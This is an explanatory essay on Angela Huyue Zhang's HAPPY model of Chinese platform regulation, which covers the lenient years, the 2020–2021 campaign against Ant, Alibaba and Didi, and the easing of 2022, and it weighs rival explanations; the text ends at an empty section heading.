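# Angela Huyue Zhang on China's platform crackdown and its reversal

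## Zhang's model and the lenient years before October 2020

For most of the 2010s the Chinese government regulated online platforms lightly. A platform is an online business that connects groups of users, such as buyers and sellers or riders and drivers. Under light rules Alibaba, in e-commerce, and Tencent, in social media and games, grew into two of the country's most valuable listed companies. As late as May 2020 the premier, Li Keqiang, told the national legislature that the government would "continue accommodative and prudential regulation" and develop the platform economy (Li 2020, *Report on the Work of the Government*). The Chinese phrase is also translated as "tolerant and cautious". That November the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate. Within months the regulators who had followed Li's formula were among the harshest in the world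 towards large technology companies.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has tried to explain how the same system produced both policies. Her curriculum vitae (Zhang, 2024) lists a Chicago doctorate on the economics of China's antitrust law, antitrust practice in Brussels and London, and posts at King's College London and the University of Hong Kong. Hardesty (2026), in *From TikTok to tech policy*, describes her as a regular columnist for Project Syndicate.

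Zhang first set out her explanation in *Agility Over Stability*, which circulated as a draft dated 28 July 2021 (Zhang 2021), while the crackdown was still under way. Regulators opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi that same month. The final version appeared in volume 63 of the *Harvard International Law Journal* (Zhang 2022). The issue is dated spring 2022 but came out late, in February 2023 according to a notice from her Hong Kong faculty (Zhang 2023). By "great reversal" she means the turn from lax to strict regulation that began in October 2020, not the softening that started in 2022.

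### The HAPPY model

Zhang treats regulation as the outcome of a strategic game among four players: the top leadership, the regulators, the firms and the public. She sums up her model as HAPPY, which stands for hierarchy, adaptability, parochialism, pliancy and yelp. Hierarchy describes the relationship among the players, and the other four terms each describe one player. She gives hierarchy the most weight because the other traits partly result from it.

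Beijing's leaders sit at the top of the hierarchy, with enormous authority and very little time. They are generalists, so they delegate most decisions to specialised agencies. Superiors appoint and grade the officials in those agencies through a personnel system called the *nomenklatura*, so an official's career depends on pleasing the level above. Firms come next. They can in theory sue a regulator, but few do. The people who use platforms or work through them are at the bottom.

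Zhang describes the leaders as adaptable. They seek legitimacy, which in her account comes from economic growth, social stability and nationalism, and they change the weight they give each as conditions change. When growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, they saw platforms as a way to move the economy from investment towards consumption. Later, heavy debts and American sanctions on the technology companies Huawei and ZTE led them to give more weight to stability and nationalism. Their weakness is that they depend on the agencies for most of their information.

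The regulators know more, but each agency guards its own field and competes with other agencies wherever their powers overlap. Officials also fear making mistakes, and Zhang thinks the anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 made this worse by discouraging initiative.

Three agencies matter most for platforms. The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, runs monetary policy and oversees financial stability. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces antitrust law and handles consumer protection, advertising and pricing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), created in 2014, coordinates the rules on data and internet security. The PBOC had a reason to worry early because, as the lender of last resort, it has to pay if a financial firm collapses. Zhang observes that other agencies suffer few consequences when their regulation fails.

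Zhang calls firms pliant, meaning that they are obedient in public but active behind the scenes. They want room to grow and know where the gaps in the rules are. One technique is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that it falls under the weakest rules or between two regulators. Ant, for example, called itself a technology company although financial services brought in almost 90% of its revenue.

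Finally, the public has to complain loudly to be heard. Consumers, merchants, drivers and couriers experience the harms directly, but a single claim is usually too small to be worth a formal complaint, and censorship keeps many small complaints from building into wider pressure. Strikes get attention, as did a courier who set himself on fire over unpaid wages. The leaders tolerate some of this protest, partly because they learn from it what their officials leave out.

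Put in motion, the parts produce a cycle:

1. The leaders signal that they want growth and innovation from a sector.
2. Regulators take the hint and avoid any case that might slow the sector down.
3. Having done little about the problems, they also report little about them. Zhang calls the resulting delay the information lag.
4. Complaints mount among people who have few ways to make them heard.
5. A crisis, or an event that regulators cannot keep to themselves, brings the matter to the top. In 2020 this was a speech in which Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, attacked China's financial regulation days before Ant's listing.
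6. The leaders mobilise the whole bureaucracy, along with the propaganda system.
7. Agencies compete to show loyalty and to gain powers. No court holds them back, and they overshoot.

In the 2021 draft, the model was called HAPAM and had "astute" firms and a partially mute public. For publication, Zhang gave platform users and workers their own tier and somewhat more voice, and she added the anti-corruption campaign as a cause of official silence. She also replaced a comparison with "bang-bang control" with the information lag. In engineering, a bang-bang controller has only two states, like a thermostat that turns a boiler fully on or fully off. The two ideas belong together, though. If such a thermostat has a slow sensor, the room gets much too cold before the boiler starts and much too hot before it stops, and a longer delay makes these swings wider.

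Zhang argues that the same thing doesn't happen in the United States because American government is "loosely coupled". Federal, state and county authorities have separate powers, agencies have more independence, the press can expose them, and companies routinely take them to court. In June 2021, despite strong public pressure to act against large technology companies, a federal judge threw out two antitrust suits against Facebook. China has no comparable check. In the HKU Bulletin's *China's Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022), she called it "an almost-extreme scenario" of fast intervention without strong institutional oversight.

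Judicial review explains the tightening phase of the cycle better than the lenient phase. A court can stop an agency that goes too far, which helps to explain why American tightening is slow, but it seldom makes an idle agency act. Zhang herself mentions America's years of lax antitrust enforcement, so a long period of leniency needs some other explanation in both countries.

She also sees the cycle in China's response to COVID-19. Officials in Wuhan ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks, and drastic national lockdowns followed once the central leadership made the outbreak public. The order of events is similar, but Wuhan's officials were withholding news of an unknown disease, whereas newspapers had covered many of the complaints about platforms for years.

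### How the lenient years worked

The central government made its support for internet businesses clear. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "Internet Plus", a five-year plan to upgrade manufacturing and services with big data, cloud computing and connected devices. Ministries and local governments hurried to produce their own plans. The tax authorities offered preferential schemes, cities paid for start-up incubators, and in 2017 eight ministries issued joint guidance to promote the sharing economy. The cabinet repeated the tolerant formula in its annual reports of 2018, 2019 and 2020. An official who opened a major case against Alibaba in those years would have been going against his superiors' stated policy.

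Companies learned to launch first and get permission afterwards. Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, held a buyer's money until the goods arrived, so strangers could trade without trusting each other. It also operated in a legal grey area, and Ma said he was prepared to go to jail for it. In 2010 the PBOC issued rules that recognised such services, and it licensed Alipay the following year. In 2013 Alibaba added Yu'e Bao, a money market fund that paid Alipay users more on their spare balances than banks did. It became the country's largest online fund, yet the PBOC set no limits on it until 2017. Didi and Uber were likewise already popular when seven ministries legalised ride-hailing in 2016.

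Internet companies helped to shape the rules that the government did write. The agencies that oversee the digital economy wrote the first draft of the E-Commerce Law, which put regulation ahead of development. Companies lobbied against it, paid for academics' research projects and conferences, and delivered their own reports to President Xi Jinping and Premier Li, who endorsed the view that the law should facilitate development. The law took five years and four rounds of legislative review, and by the time it passed in August 2018, the drafters had dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties on platforms. The ride-hailing rules were also relaxed. An early version required companies to sign labour contracts with drivers, but the final one let them choose other kinds of agreement.

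Zhang divides the people who carried this influence into two groups. "Information intermediaries" are former officials and academics who know how the agencies think and what they are planning. "Political intermediaries" are investors with family ties to leaders, or with high rank in state companies and funds, who buy into a technology firm early and profit when it lists. A regulator who hurts the firm also hurts these investors. When Alibaba went public in 2014, *The New York Times* reported on such holdings and quoted an analyst who thought it would take "a seismic effort to topple an Alibaba". A later government investigation found well-connected investors behind Ant too, alongside the national pension fund and several large state-owned institutions. Such shared ownership gives officials a motive to hold back, but it is only weak evidence that they did so for that reason, since the official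 growth policy also favored leniency.

The inertia was clearest in antitrust enforcement. In 2015 JD.com, Alibaba's main rival in online retail, complained to the antitrust authority about "choose one from two", Alibaba's demand that merchants not sell on a competing platform, but the authority opened no antitrust case. Officials handled such complaints under other laws, whose maximum fines were so low that companies paid them and continued the conduct.

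Mergers also escaped antitrust review. Chinese internet firms get around limits on foreign ownership with a "variable interest entity", a set of contracts that passes a Chinese company's profits to an offshore holding company whose shares foreigners can buy. No agency wanted to rule on a deal that involved one, because a ruling might make the structure look legal. Alibaba and Tencent therefore made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority.

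Delay did the most harm in peer-to-peer lending, in which a website matches savers with borrowers without a bank in between. Small private businesses needed it because state banks preferred to lend to large state-owned companies. Existing financial rules did not cover it, and it was unclear which regulator was responsible. The number of platforms rose from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015. The State Council issued general guidance only in 2015, and the banking regulator followed with detailed rules in 2016. By then Ezubao, one of the largest platforms, had turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. It had defrauded more than 900,000 users of almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. In 2016 almost half of the platforms were in serious difficulty. The crackdowns that followed set off another wave of defaults in 2018, and by late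 2020 regulators had closed almost the entire industry.

This shows the whole cycle on a small scale, from tolerance to overcorrection, but it complicates the chronology because it was well under way before October 2020. Regulators had also begun tightening elsewhere by then, for example by limiting Yu'e Bao. The great reversal was a change in policy towards platforms as a group, and policy towards some parts of finance had tightened several years earlier.

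### Did the leaders not know, or did they wait?

Zhang makes two claims about the lenient years that are easy to confuse. The first is that the leaders wanted platforms to grow and were willing to go easy on them, and the second is that they found out about the damage too late. The first has ample support and would be enough by itself to produce years of light regulation, so it is unclear how much the information lag adds to the explanation.

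The leaders knew about some of the problems with platforms. According to the State Council's *Premier Li urges inclusive attitude to further promote sharing economy* (2017), Li told a cabinet meeting in June 2017 that shared bicycles had led to vandalism and bad parking, but he also told officials to avoid harsh measures. He cited Tencent's messaging service WeChat as a success that old-fashioned regulation would have prevented. A premier could know about these bicycle problems without knowing how much risk a lending platform was carrying.

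Finance is harder to explain by the lag. An agency could not have kept protests in 34 cities from the leadership. In 2017 the central government created a commission under Vice Premier Liu He to stop new financial products from falling between regulators, and by 2018 the PBOC was drafting stricter capital and risk rules for financial technology companies. Zhang's own article reports all of this. It also says that the PBOC, the best-informed agency, deliberately supported Yu'e Bao in its early days because it wanted to liberalise the financial market. The leaders could also act quickly on the internet when they wanted to. Zhang notes that the Cyber Security Law took one year to draft, compared with five for the E-Commerce Law, because the leaders wanted it quickly.

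Lizhi Liu, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, calls the leniency "strategic nonregulation" in *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, an interview about her 2024 book on Chinese e-commerce. She means that the state sees problems growing and has the power to act, but holds off because it wants the industry to develop. Around 2010, she says, banks noticed that money was moving into payment apps. The central government tolerated this, partly because it hoped competition would force the banks to reform. It also believed the risks were manageable, since it could always regulate internet services or shut them down.

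Some of Liu's evidence is local. In one village she visited between 2013 and 2017, farmers had built illegal extensions to store goods for online sale. The authorities demolished similar buildings in the surrounding villages but left these alone. Officials also knew that most online sellers paid little or no tax. One merchant told her, "No regulation is the best support." These stories show that local officials chose not to act, but not that Beijing knew. Zhang's model predicts that local officials will ignore violations and report nothing, and Liu herself says that the central government often cannot fully monitor local governments.

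One version of the information lag withstands most of these objections. The leaders may have had plenty of information but too little bad news. On the E-Commerce Law, reports from Alibaba and Tencent reached Xi and Li directly, while couriers and small merchants had no such access. Leaders who hear mainly from those who benefit from leniency can choose it deliberately and still misjudge the harm it does. The lag also helps explain why the turn was so sudden, since we would expect leaders who had watched the harm grow all along to tighten gradually. Liu instead attributes the suddenness to overconfidence on both sides in 2020. Technology executives assumed that the tolerance would last, and the government, having just contained the first wave of COVID-19, felt able to take on something else.

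Dated internal reports would show whether an information lag or strategic nonregulation explains the leniency. If warnings about Ant's lending or Alibaba's exclusive contracts reached the top leaders in, say, 2017 and nothing happened, the leaders chose to wait. If the warnings first arrived in the autumn of 2020 and action followed within days, the lag was real. Without such reports, what ended the leniency can still distinguish the two explanations. An information lag should end soon after bad news becomes impossible to hide, whatever the state of the economy, whereas strategic nonregulation should last as long as the leaders feel they need the growth.

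On that test, the evidence up to mid-2020 favours Liu. In 2018, public fury over the rape and murder of passengers by drivers on a Didi carpooling service forced the company to shut the service down, and regulators in several large cities tightened their rules. Although the whole country knew about the attacks, the cabinet repeated its tolerant formula in 2019 and again in May 2020, just after a quarter in which the economy shrank. The evidence from autumn 2020 is much harder to interpret because the government's new confidence and Jack Ma's speech came at almost the same time, and either explanation predicts that the leniency would end about then.

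## The campaign against Ant, Alibaba and Didi, 2020 to 2021

On 3 November 2020, the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant Group's share sale, which was two days away and would have been the largest in history. Investors had valued the company at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan. The halt began the campaign against platform companies, and Zhang uses Ant as her most detailed example of how tolerance turns into a crackdown.

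### Ant and the central bank

The dispute was about what kind of company Ant was. It arranged small loans for hundreds of millions of people and small businesses, but according to its listing documents, banks supplied almost 98% of the money. If borrowers stopped paying, the banks would take nearly all the loss. A company that gains from more lending and loses little from defaults has a reason to lend too freely, a problem economists call moral hazard.

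Ant nevertheless presented itself as a technology company. In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, Zhang pointed out that Ant had dropped the word "Financial" from its name in July 2020 and called its business "tech-fin" rather than "fintech". The label kept bank regulation away. It also raised the price of Ant's shares, because technology companies were worth about four times as much as banks relative to their profits.

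The PBOC had recent reasons to worry. In the same interview, Zhang mentioned Anbang and the Tomorrow Group, two private financial groups with concentrated and opaque ownership that had ended in scandal. Baoshang Bank, which Tomorrow controlled, had needed a rescue. Ant, which Ma controlled, was far bigger. The PBOC was already drafting stricter rules in 2018, and it issued more notices on digital finance in the summer of 2020. After Ant had applied to list, the PBOC published draft rules that would treat Ant as a financial holding company.

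The securities regulator wanted the opposite. The Trump administration was threatening to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, and China had opened a new technology board in Shanghai to bring them home. Ant would have been its star listing, so the regulator rushed the application through. Then came the speech:

- On 24 October, Ma told a financial summit in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. He called the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank regulation, a "club for the elderly".
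- On 31 October, the financial stability committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that the same rules should apply to all similar financial businesses. A newspaper affiliated with the PBOC began a three-day series of commentaries that rebutted Ma's speech point by point.
- On 2 November, four financial regulators summoned Ma and other Ant executives. They also published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank.
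- On 3 November, the Shanghai exchange halted the listing and cited changes in the regulatory environment.

The 30% rule affected the core of Ant's business. On a loan of 10,000 yuan, Ant's side had typically put up around 200 yuan. Under the draft it would have to put up 3,000, fifteen times as much. Ant would then lose significant sums when it chose borrowers badly, and it would need much more capital to keep lending on the same scale, as a bank does.

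Zhang reads the speech as Ma's last attempt to lobby against rules he saw coming. In her account, it backfired because it publicly challenged the regulators' authority. Officials who had kept their concerns to themselves then took them to the top leaders, who were already nervous about financial stability and acted within days.

Zhang's evidence is weakest at the point where, in her account, the information lag ends. For her claim that regulators stopped withholding information and went to the leadership, she relies on a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 November 2020, which is also her source for the leaders' anger and the committee's decision. The article may well be accurate, but it is unclear what the regulators still had to hide. The press had covered the PBOC's plans for stricter rules in November 2018, and Liu He's committee existed to catch such problems. Perhaps officials had withheld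 how large Ant's lending had become, or how much it alarmed them.

The newspaper commentaries are better evidence for another of Zhang's claims, that the campaign grew out of a real quarrel between Ant and its regulators. The commentaries accused financial technology companies of creating systemic risk, encouraging students to overspend and collecting too much personal data, and called for tighter control of who could enter the market. These were old complaints. Zhang also thinks the PBOC published the commentaries to get its version out first. That is less certain, because the earliest one she cites is dated 31 October, the day of the committee's decision, so the bank may have been following a signal.

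After Ant's listing collapsed, regulators told the company on 26 December to separate its payment service from its lending, hold more capital and reorganise as a financial holding company. They thought it was slow to comply, so in April 2021 they summoned it again, together with twelve other financial technology businesses, and made stricter demands.

### Alibaba and the spread to antitrust

About a week after the summons, SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms. On 11 December the Politburo, the committee of the party's most senior leaders, made "strengthening antitrust regulation and preventing the excessive expansion of capital" a priority. The campaign had started with a dispute over lending and now covered the whole platform economy.

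SAMR's first penalties were tiny. According to East Asia Forum's *China ups anti-monopoly reforms to curb digital platform power* (2021), SAMR fined Alibaba and China Literature, a Tencent company, about $76,500 each for completing acquisitions without seeking approval. Alibaba had acquired a $2.6 billion stake in a chain of department stores. The law capped such fines at 500,000 yuan, and SAMR did not undo the deals.

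A company that abuses a dominant market position faces a much larger fine. On 24 December SAMR raided Alibaba and announced an investigation of "choose one from two", the demand that merchants not sell on rival sites. The reporters Jane Zhang and Celia Chen wrote in *Alibaba antitrust investigation* that platforms could punish merchants who did so by cutting the traffic to their shops or removing their products.

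SAMR finished the case in less than four months, though large antitrust cases often take years. Alibaba's cooperation sped it up and is a very good example of what Zhang means by a pliant firm. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* explains that SAMR could publish its decision on 10 April 2021, four days after sending the formal charges, because Alibaba gave up its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing. In an open letter on the day of the fine, *A Letter to Our Customers and to the Community* (2021), Alibaba credited its growth to "sound government regulation" and declared itself "full of gratitude and respect".

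SAMR concluded that Alibaba had shut out competitors and, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021), that it had impeded the free flow of goods and stifled innovation. The decision, which Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* quotes at length, set the fine at 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, which were 455.712 billion yuan. The fine came to 18.228 billion yuan, or almost $2.8 billion. This was three times the previous Chinese antitrust record, which the law firm Han Kun puts at 6.088 billion yuan in 2015. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, noted in *Alibaba antitrust investigation* that the law allowed fines of 1% to 10% of annual revenue, so the fine was still well below the maximum.

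The decision also contained a proper legal argument. Alibaba wanted SAMR to consider only the market for sites where businesses sell to consumers, leaving out sites where individuals sell to each other. SAMR rejected this over sixteen paragraphs, reasoning that both kinds of site offer sellers much the same service and that a platform can turn one into the other by changing its rules.

By SAMR's figures, Alibaba was more dominant in 2015, the year of JD.com's complaint, than in 2019, the last year SAMR examined. Over that period, its share of service revenue among the ten main platforms fell from 86% to 71%, and its share of all online retail sales fell from 76% to 62%. The authorities could have made the dominance part of the case five years earlier, which supports the view that policy rather than a lack of evidence held them back.

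Along with the fine came sixteen requests in a document of administrative guidance, which sets out what a regulator expects but is not legally binding. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that SAMR had never before published such a letter with an antitrust fine. Some of the requests were ordinary antitrust matters, such as notifying mergers and training staff. Others asked Alibaba to:

- use neutral search algorithms and protect personal information
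- avoid "unfair and high service fees"
- improve the way it handled complaints
- open its data and payment resources to other platforms
- offer good service to small businesses

Alibaba had to submit a plan by 30 April and a report on its own compliance every year for three years.

Zhang argues that SAMR used an antitrust case to increase its power in the other fields it oversees. A few days later, SAMR and other agencies summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct their conduct. JD.com, whose complaint had described the practice, publicly promised to obey the laws on consumer protection, e-commerce, monopolies, advertising and prices, all of which SAMR enforces.

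Most of this was still within SAMR's authority. But SAMR gained discretion, because nobody had defined an unfairly high fee and Alibaba could not know when it had done enough. The company promised to spend billions on cutting merchants' costs, which no law required. The PBOC overreached more clearly in January 2021, when it published draft rules for online payments that mentioned breaking up a dominant company. It has no power to enforce the antitrust law, which does not provide for breaking up a company that abuses its dominance.

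Companies could still win concessions during the campaign. SAMR's draft guidelines would have let officials skip defining the market in difficult cases and consider a platform's data when deciding whether rivals could do without access to it. SAMR dropped both provisions from the final version of February 2021, which also gave companies more ways to justify their conduct. Zhang attributes the changes to lobbying. In her model, agencies overshoot once the leaders give the signal, but here SAMR gave up rules that would have made later cases easier to win.

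SAMR nevertheless continued, opening a similar investigation of the delivery company Meituan in late April and blocking a merger in July between Huya and Douyu, the two largest sites for watching live video games.

### Didi

Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. Two days later, the CAC announced a cybersecurity investigation of the company. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. China already had several laws on data and network security, but regulators had opened few investigations under them. The Didi investigation was the first major cybersecurity review of a Chinese technology company, and the office in charge of it was created only in 2020.

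The CAC had reportedly urged Didi to postpone the listing and examine its data security first, but Didi quickly went ahead. Zhang therefore interprets the investigation as retaliation. Announcing it just after the shares began trading damaged Didi's reputation when that would hurt most, and other companies considering listing abroad could see the result.

Another explanation is less personal. American regulators were pressing Chinese companies listed in the United States to hand over their audit papers, and officials in Beijing worried about what data might go with them. No rule required a company to pass a security review before listing overseas, so the CAC could advise Didi to wait but had no clear power to force it to. When that advice failed, an investigation was one of its few remaining options. But a worry about data does not explain why the CAC waited until after the listing to make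 its announcement, and Zhang's reading explains that better. The account of the earlier advice, like that of Ant and the leaders, comes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Within days, the State Council called for closer oversight of overseas listings, and the CAC published draft measures that would require companies holding large amounts of data to undergo a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. The measures would give an internet regulator a say over which companies could raise money on foreign stock markets.

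Didi's case fits Zhang's description of ambitious agencies much better than it fits the information lag. The CAC knew about the problem in advance and had told the company about it. Neither Didi nor Ma was very pliant, at least in the sense of being obedient. Both built their businesses by testing how much regulators would tolerate, and both misjudged how much patience regulators had left.

### Other explanations of the campaign

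Many Western news reports treated the Ant case as punishment for Jack Ma. That is probably the best explanation of the timing, since the PBOC had been worried for at least two years and the securities regulator had let the listing through, yet nobody stopped it until ten days after the speech. But it does not explain why the regulators' demands resembled rules that the PBOC had been working on since 2018, or why the campaign went on to Meituan and Didi. Zhang accepts that the speech was the trigger, but argues that Ant would have faced stricter rules anyway, though possibly after the listing, when new shareholders would have borne the cost.

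Because the turn was so sudden, people also speculated that factions of the political elite were fighting. Ant's case gives this some support, since the leaders were reportedly uneasy about the well-connected investors behind its complex ownership, and stopping the listing denied those investors a very large profit. A factional motive would explain the interest in who owned Ant, which a dispute over lending risk does not. It works less well for Alibaba, whose early backers had been able to sell their shares since 2014, and it does little to explain why the CAC would care where Didi listed. Stopping Ant's listing also hurt the national pension fund and large state institutions, so it was a poor way to target any one faction.

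A more popular view is that the party wanted control over private business. Zhang told The Wire China that this was "overly simplistic", because the government had strong and legitimate reasons for acting in each case. Each agency did pursue harms in its own field, and the United States and the European Union were also taking on large technology companies at the time. But the legitimate reasons had existed for years, so they can't explain why the agencies all moved within nine months of each other. The Politburo's phrase about the expansion of capital was also much broader than exclusive contracts or risky loans. The wish for control better explains that breadth, and the vague guidance that left companies permanently unsure of their position. Leaders could easily have wanted both to fix the problems and to have more obedient companies.

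The last explanation is regulatory capacity. In March 2018 the government reorganised its agencies. It merged the banking and insurance regulators and gave the PBOC the job of drafting their most important rules. It combined three antitrust authorities, which had separately handled prices, mergers and other abuses, into SAMR. The CAC came directly under the party's Central Committee, and its work expanded from online content to data security. On this view, the reorganisation mattered because a signal from the top achieves little when nobody is clearly in charge.

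This helps explain why the three cases looked so different, which the HAPPY model leaves open. Finance still had several regulators, and one was rushing Ant's listing through while another was trying to restrain the company, so the listing was stopped only at the last minute. SAMR was the sole antitrust regulator but remained an ordinary government ministry, and it issued a reasoned decision against Alibaba with a fine below the maximum. The CAC was also the sole regulator in its field, and it had a direct line to the party leadership. It moved against Didi within two days and explained little.

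The new structure was in place by 2018, yet SAMR took no action against "choose one from two" for more than two years, while the cabinet kept calling for tolerance. SAMR showed some signs of movement in April 2020, when it accepted its first merger filing involving a variable interest entity. But its antitrust bureau had only about forty officials in 2021, and the government did not raise the bureau's rank until that November, after the Alibaba and Meituan fines. The reorganisation does explain how the agencies could move so fast, since in 2015 the three antitrust authorities would first have had to settle which of them should take the Alibaba case. But the reason they all started when they did must lie with the leadership, as Zhang maintains.

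## What the campaign changed and how it was eased, 2021 to early 2025

In *Agility Over Stability*, Zhang counts the regulators among the campaign's biggest winners. SAMR's antitrust bureau was reportedly set to grow from about forty officials to 100, and then to 150 within five years, with more money for daily work and research. The CAC gained a say over foreign listings. Zhang notes that such institutional changes can outlast a campaign. She also worries about side effects, because companies lobby harder when an agency can hurt them more, and officials with greater powers get better job offers from the industry they regulate.

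The campaign brought promises to merchants, drivers and couriers. In May 2021 eight ministries summoned ten ride-hailing and delivery businesses and urged them to charge less and treat drivers better. Didi said that only 2.7% of its orders carried a commission above 30% and that its overall margin was 3.1%, but all ten companies promised to reform. Wang Xing, the head of Meituan, also pledged to give away shares worth $2.27 billion, and Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, pledged $2 billion of his own. Tencent promised about $7.7 billion for social and environmental projects. Zhang describes this as a transfer from platforms' shareholders to platform users and the public, which earned the government popular support.

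Chinese antitrust law gives officials no clear power to order lower fees or better pay, so they pressed these demands through meetings and guidance. Zhang compared this with the case of Qualcomm, the American chip designer, which an earlier Chinese antitrust authority fined in 2015. Qualcomm offered to cut its royalties, but the authority left this offer out of its final decision. The guidance for Alibaba was to last three years, until 2024, and Zhang doubted that "voluntary" commitments would survive the end of the campaign. She also warned that costly labour rules could leave gig workers with fewer jobs or lower wages.

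The government also wanted technology companies to take on harder technology. In December 2020 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, criticised them for competing over group grocery orders and urged them to pursue scientific breakthroughs. Zhang argues that the campaign pushed them towards chips, cloud computing and robotics, but her evidence for this is weak. She lists Alibaba's $28 billion for cloud computing as following the campaign, but the news report she cites for it dates from April 2020, six months before the campaign began. Tencent's $70 billion for digital infrastructure dates from May 2020. Meituan did raise $10 billion for delivery vehicles and robots in 2021, but Zhang concedes that the big companies had already been moving in this direction for a while.

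Investors bore most of the visible cost. Chinese technology companies lost more than $800 billion in market value within six months of their peak in February 2021. Shareholders were so nervous that Meituan lost $26 billion in two days after Wang posted an ancient poem about an emperor who suppressed dissent. In a May 2022 Project Syndicate column, Zhang (2022) put the total loss at over $1.5 trillion, while her book *High Wire* (2024) gives $2 trillion by March 2022. The estimates presumably cover different companies or dates.

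These figures also reflect American threats to delist Chinese companies and, by 2022, lockdowns, so they don't isolate the effect of platform regulation. Zhang's account of the investor panic also includes the sudden ban on for-profit tutoring in July 2021. A commentary from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, objects to treating such measures as part of one crackdown. It argues that the restrictions on online education and video games had more to do with political ideology than with technology regulation.

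### The competition problems that remained

Zhang thought the campaign had yet to address the three main sources of Alibaba and Tencent's power. Ending their dominance might have justified some of the harm the campaign caused.

The first was data, because a lender that can see years of someone's purchases can judge their credit better than a new rival can. Before the campaign, the PBOC had asked Alibaba and Tencent for such data, and they refused because their customers had not consented. During the campaign, it pressed Ant to put its data into a credit-scoring company with other shareholders, two of them state-owned. But China's new privacy law, in force from November 2021, also required consent for many transfers, so stricter privacy protection made it harder for regulators to make companies share data with competitors.

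Closed ecosystems were another barrier. Tencent's WeChat blocked content from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, so a video company outside Tencent's group could not easily reach WeChat's users. Douyin's owner, ByteDance, sued Tencent in February 2021, and Tencent countersued. Such cases are slow, and in an earlier one Douyin dropped its suit after Tencent got the dispute moved to its home city of Shenzhen. In July 2021 the industry ministry started a six-month programme against unfair practices, including blocking. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly considering opening their services to each other, though Zhang was unsure how far they would go.

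Finally, the two companies had bought up start-ups, and SAMR's small fines for unreported deals left those purchases in place. Three decisions on Tencent, all from July 2021, show how cautious SAMR was:

| Deal | Overlap between the companies | SAMR's decision | Tencent's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Music's earlier purchase of China Music | About 30% and 40% of online music | End exclusive contracts with record labels | Kept the combined business |
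| Merger of Huya and Douyu | About 40% and 30% of live game streaming | Prohibited | Kept sole control of Huya and joint control of Douyu |
| Purchase of Sogou, a search engine | Few direct overlaps | Approved without conditions | Gained a service with over 700 million users |

The decision to block Huya's merger with Douyu changed the least, though it looks the toughest. Tencent already controlled Huya and shared control of Douyu, so the merger would only have given it sole control of Douyu. Blocking the merger left Tencent with a stake in both competitors, which could still coordinate. In the music case, SAMR treated a merger as if the only problem were the company's conduct afterwards. In the Sogou case, it asked whether Sogou and Tencent already competed, but did not act on the possibility that Sogou would have become a threat to Tencent later.

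Investors can link competitors too. In her interview with The Wire China, Zhang pointed out that the Chinese arm of the investment firm Sequoia had stakes in more than 300 technology companies by the end of 2020, including Alibaba and its rivals JD.com and Pinduoduo. She thought it had helped arrange the mergers of Meituan with Dianping and of Didi with Uber's Chinese business.

### Zhang's forecast and the first signals

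Zhang concluded her article by writing that the campaign came at "a dear price", which "may cause regulators to relax their harsh regulation" and give businesses more room. This happened, although it is hard to say how far ahead she saw it. In the abstract of her July 2021 draft, written at the height of the campaign, she already doubted that the changes would last and warned that the policy swing could cause financial and social turmoil. The final article has notes from late February 2022 and page proofs from that October, and the first clear official signal of the easing came between those dates.

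Liu He's financial stability committee, which had turned against Ant in October 2020, gave that signal on 16 March 2022. According to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022), the committee wanted agencies to finish their work on the large platforms as soon as possible, through "standard, transparent, and predictable regulation". Any agency planning a policy that could move the capital market had to coordinate with the financial regulators first. The committee also promised to support companies that wanted to list overseas, less than a year after the CAC had acted against Didi.

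The economy was in trouble, and Atlantic Council's *Beijing's message to financial markets* describes the statement as a reaction to a sell-off earlier that week, when Chinese shares and bonds fell by margins not seen since 2008. It lists a new COVID-19 outbreak, defaults by property developers and the threat of delisting in the United States among the causes. Mainland shares rose by 3.5% to 4% on the day of the statement. The newsletter Sinocism was more restrained, expecting the government to keep the regulations but carry them out better.

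In April 2022, COVID restrictions affected 373 million people, more than a quarter of the population, and manufacturing output fell sharply, according to Axios' *China's top leaders signal reprieve for tech companies* (2022). BusinessLIVE's *China Politburo's support for economy lifts markets* (2022) reported that private economists doubted the country could reach its 5.5% growth target without heavy stimulus. On 29 April the Politburo, with Xi presiding, called on officials to complete the rectification of platforms and move to "regularized supervision". In the official account, translated in CSIS's *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022), the Politburo blamed COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine for the growing risks to the economy.

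On 17 May 2022 Liu He told a meeting of China's top political advisory body that the government should support platforms, private business and digital companies' listings at home and abroad, as translated in DigiChina's *Liu He* (2022). He also wanted platforms to join national science projects, so the pressure on them to do harder research continued during the easing. By then, promises no longer reassured investors. Fortune (2022) reported that Hong Kong's main index of technology shares slipped 0.6% the next day. It was still about two-thirds below its 2021 peak.

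### Closing the cases

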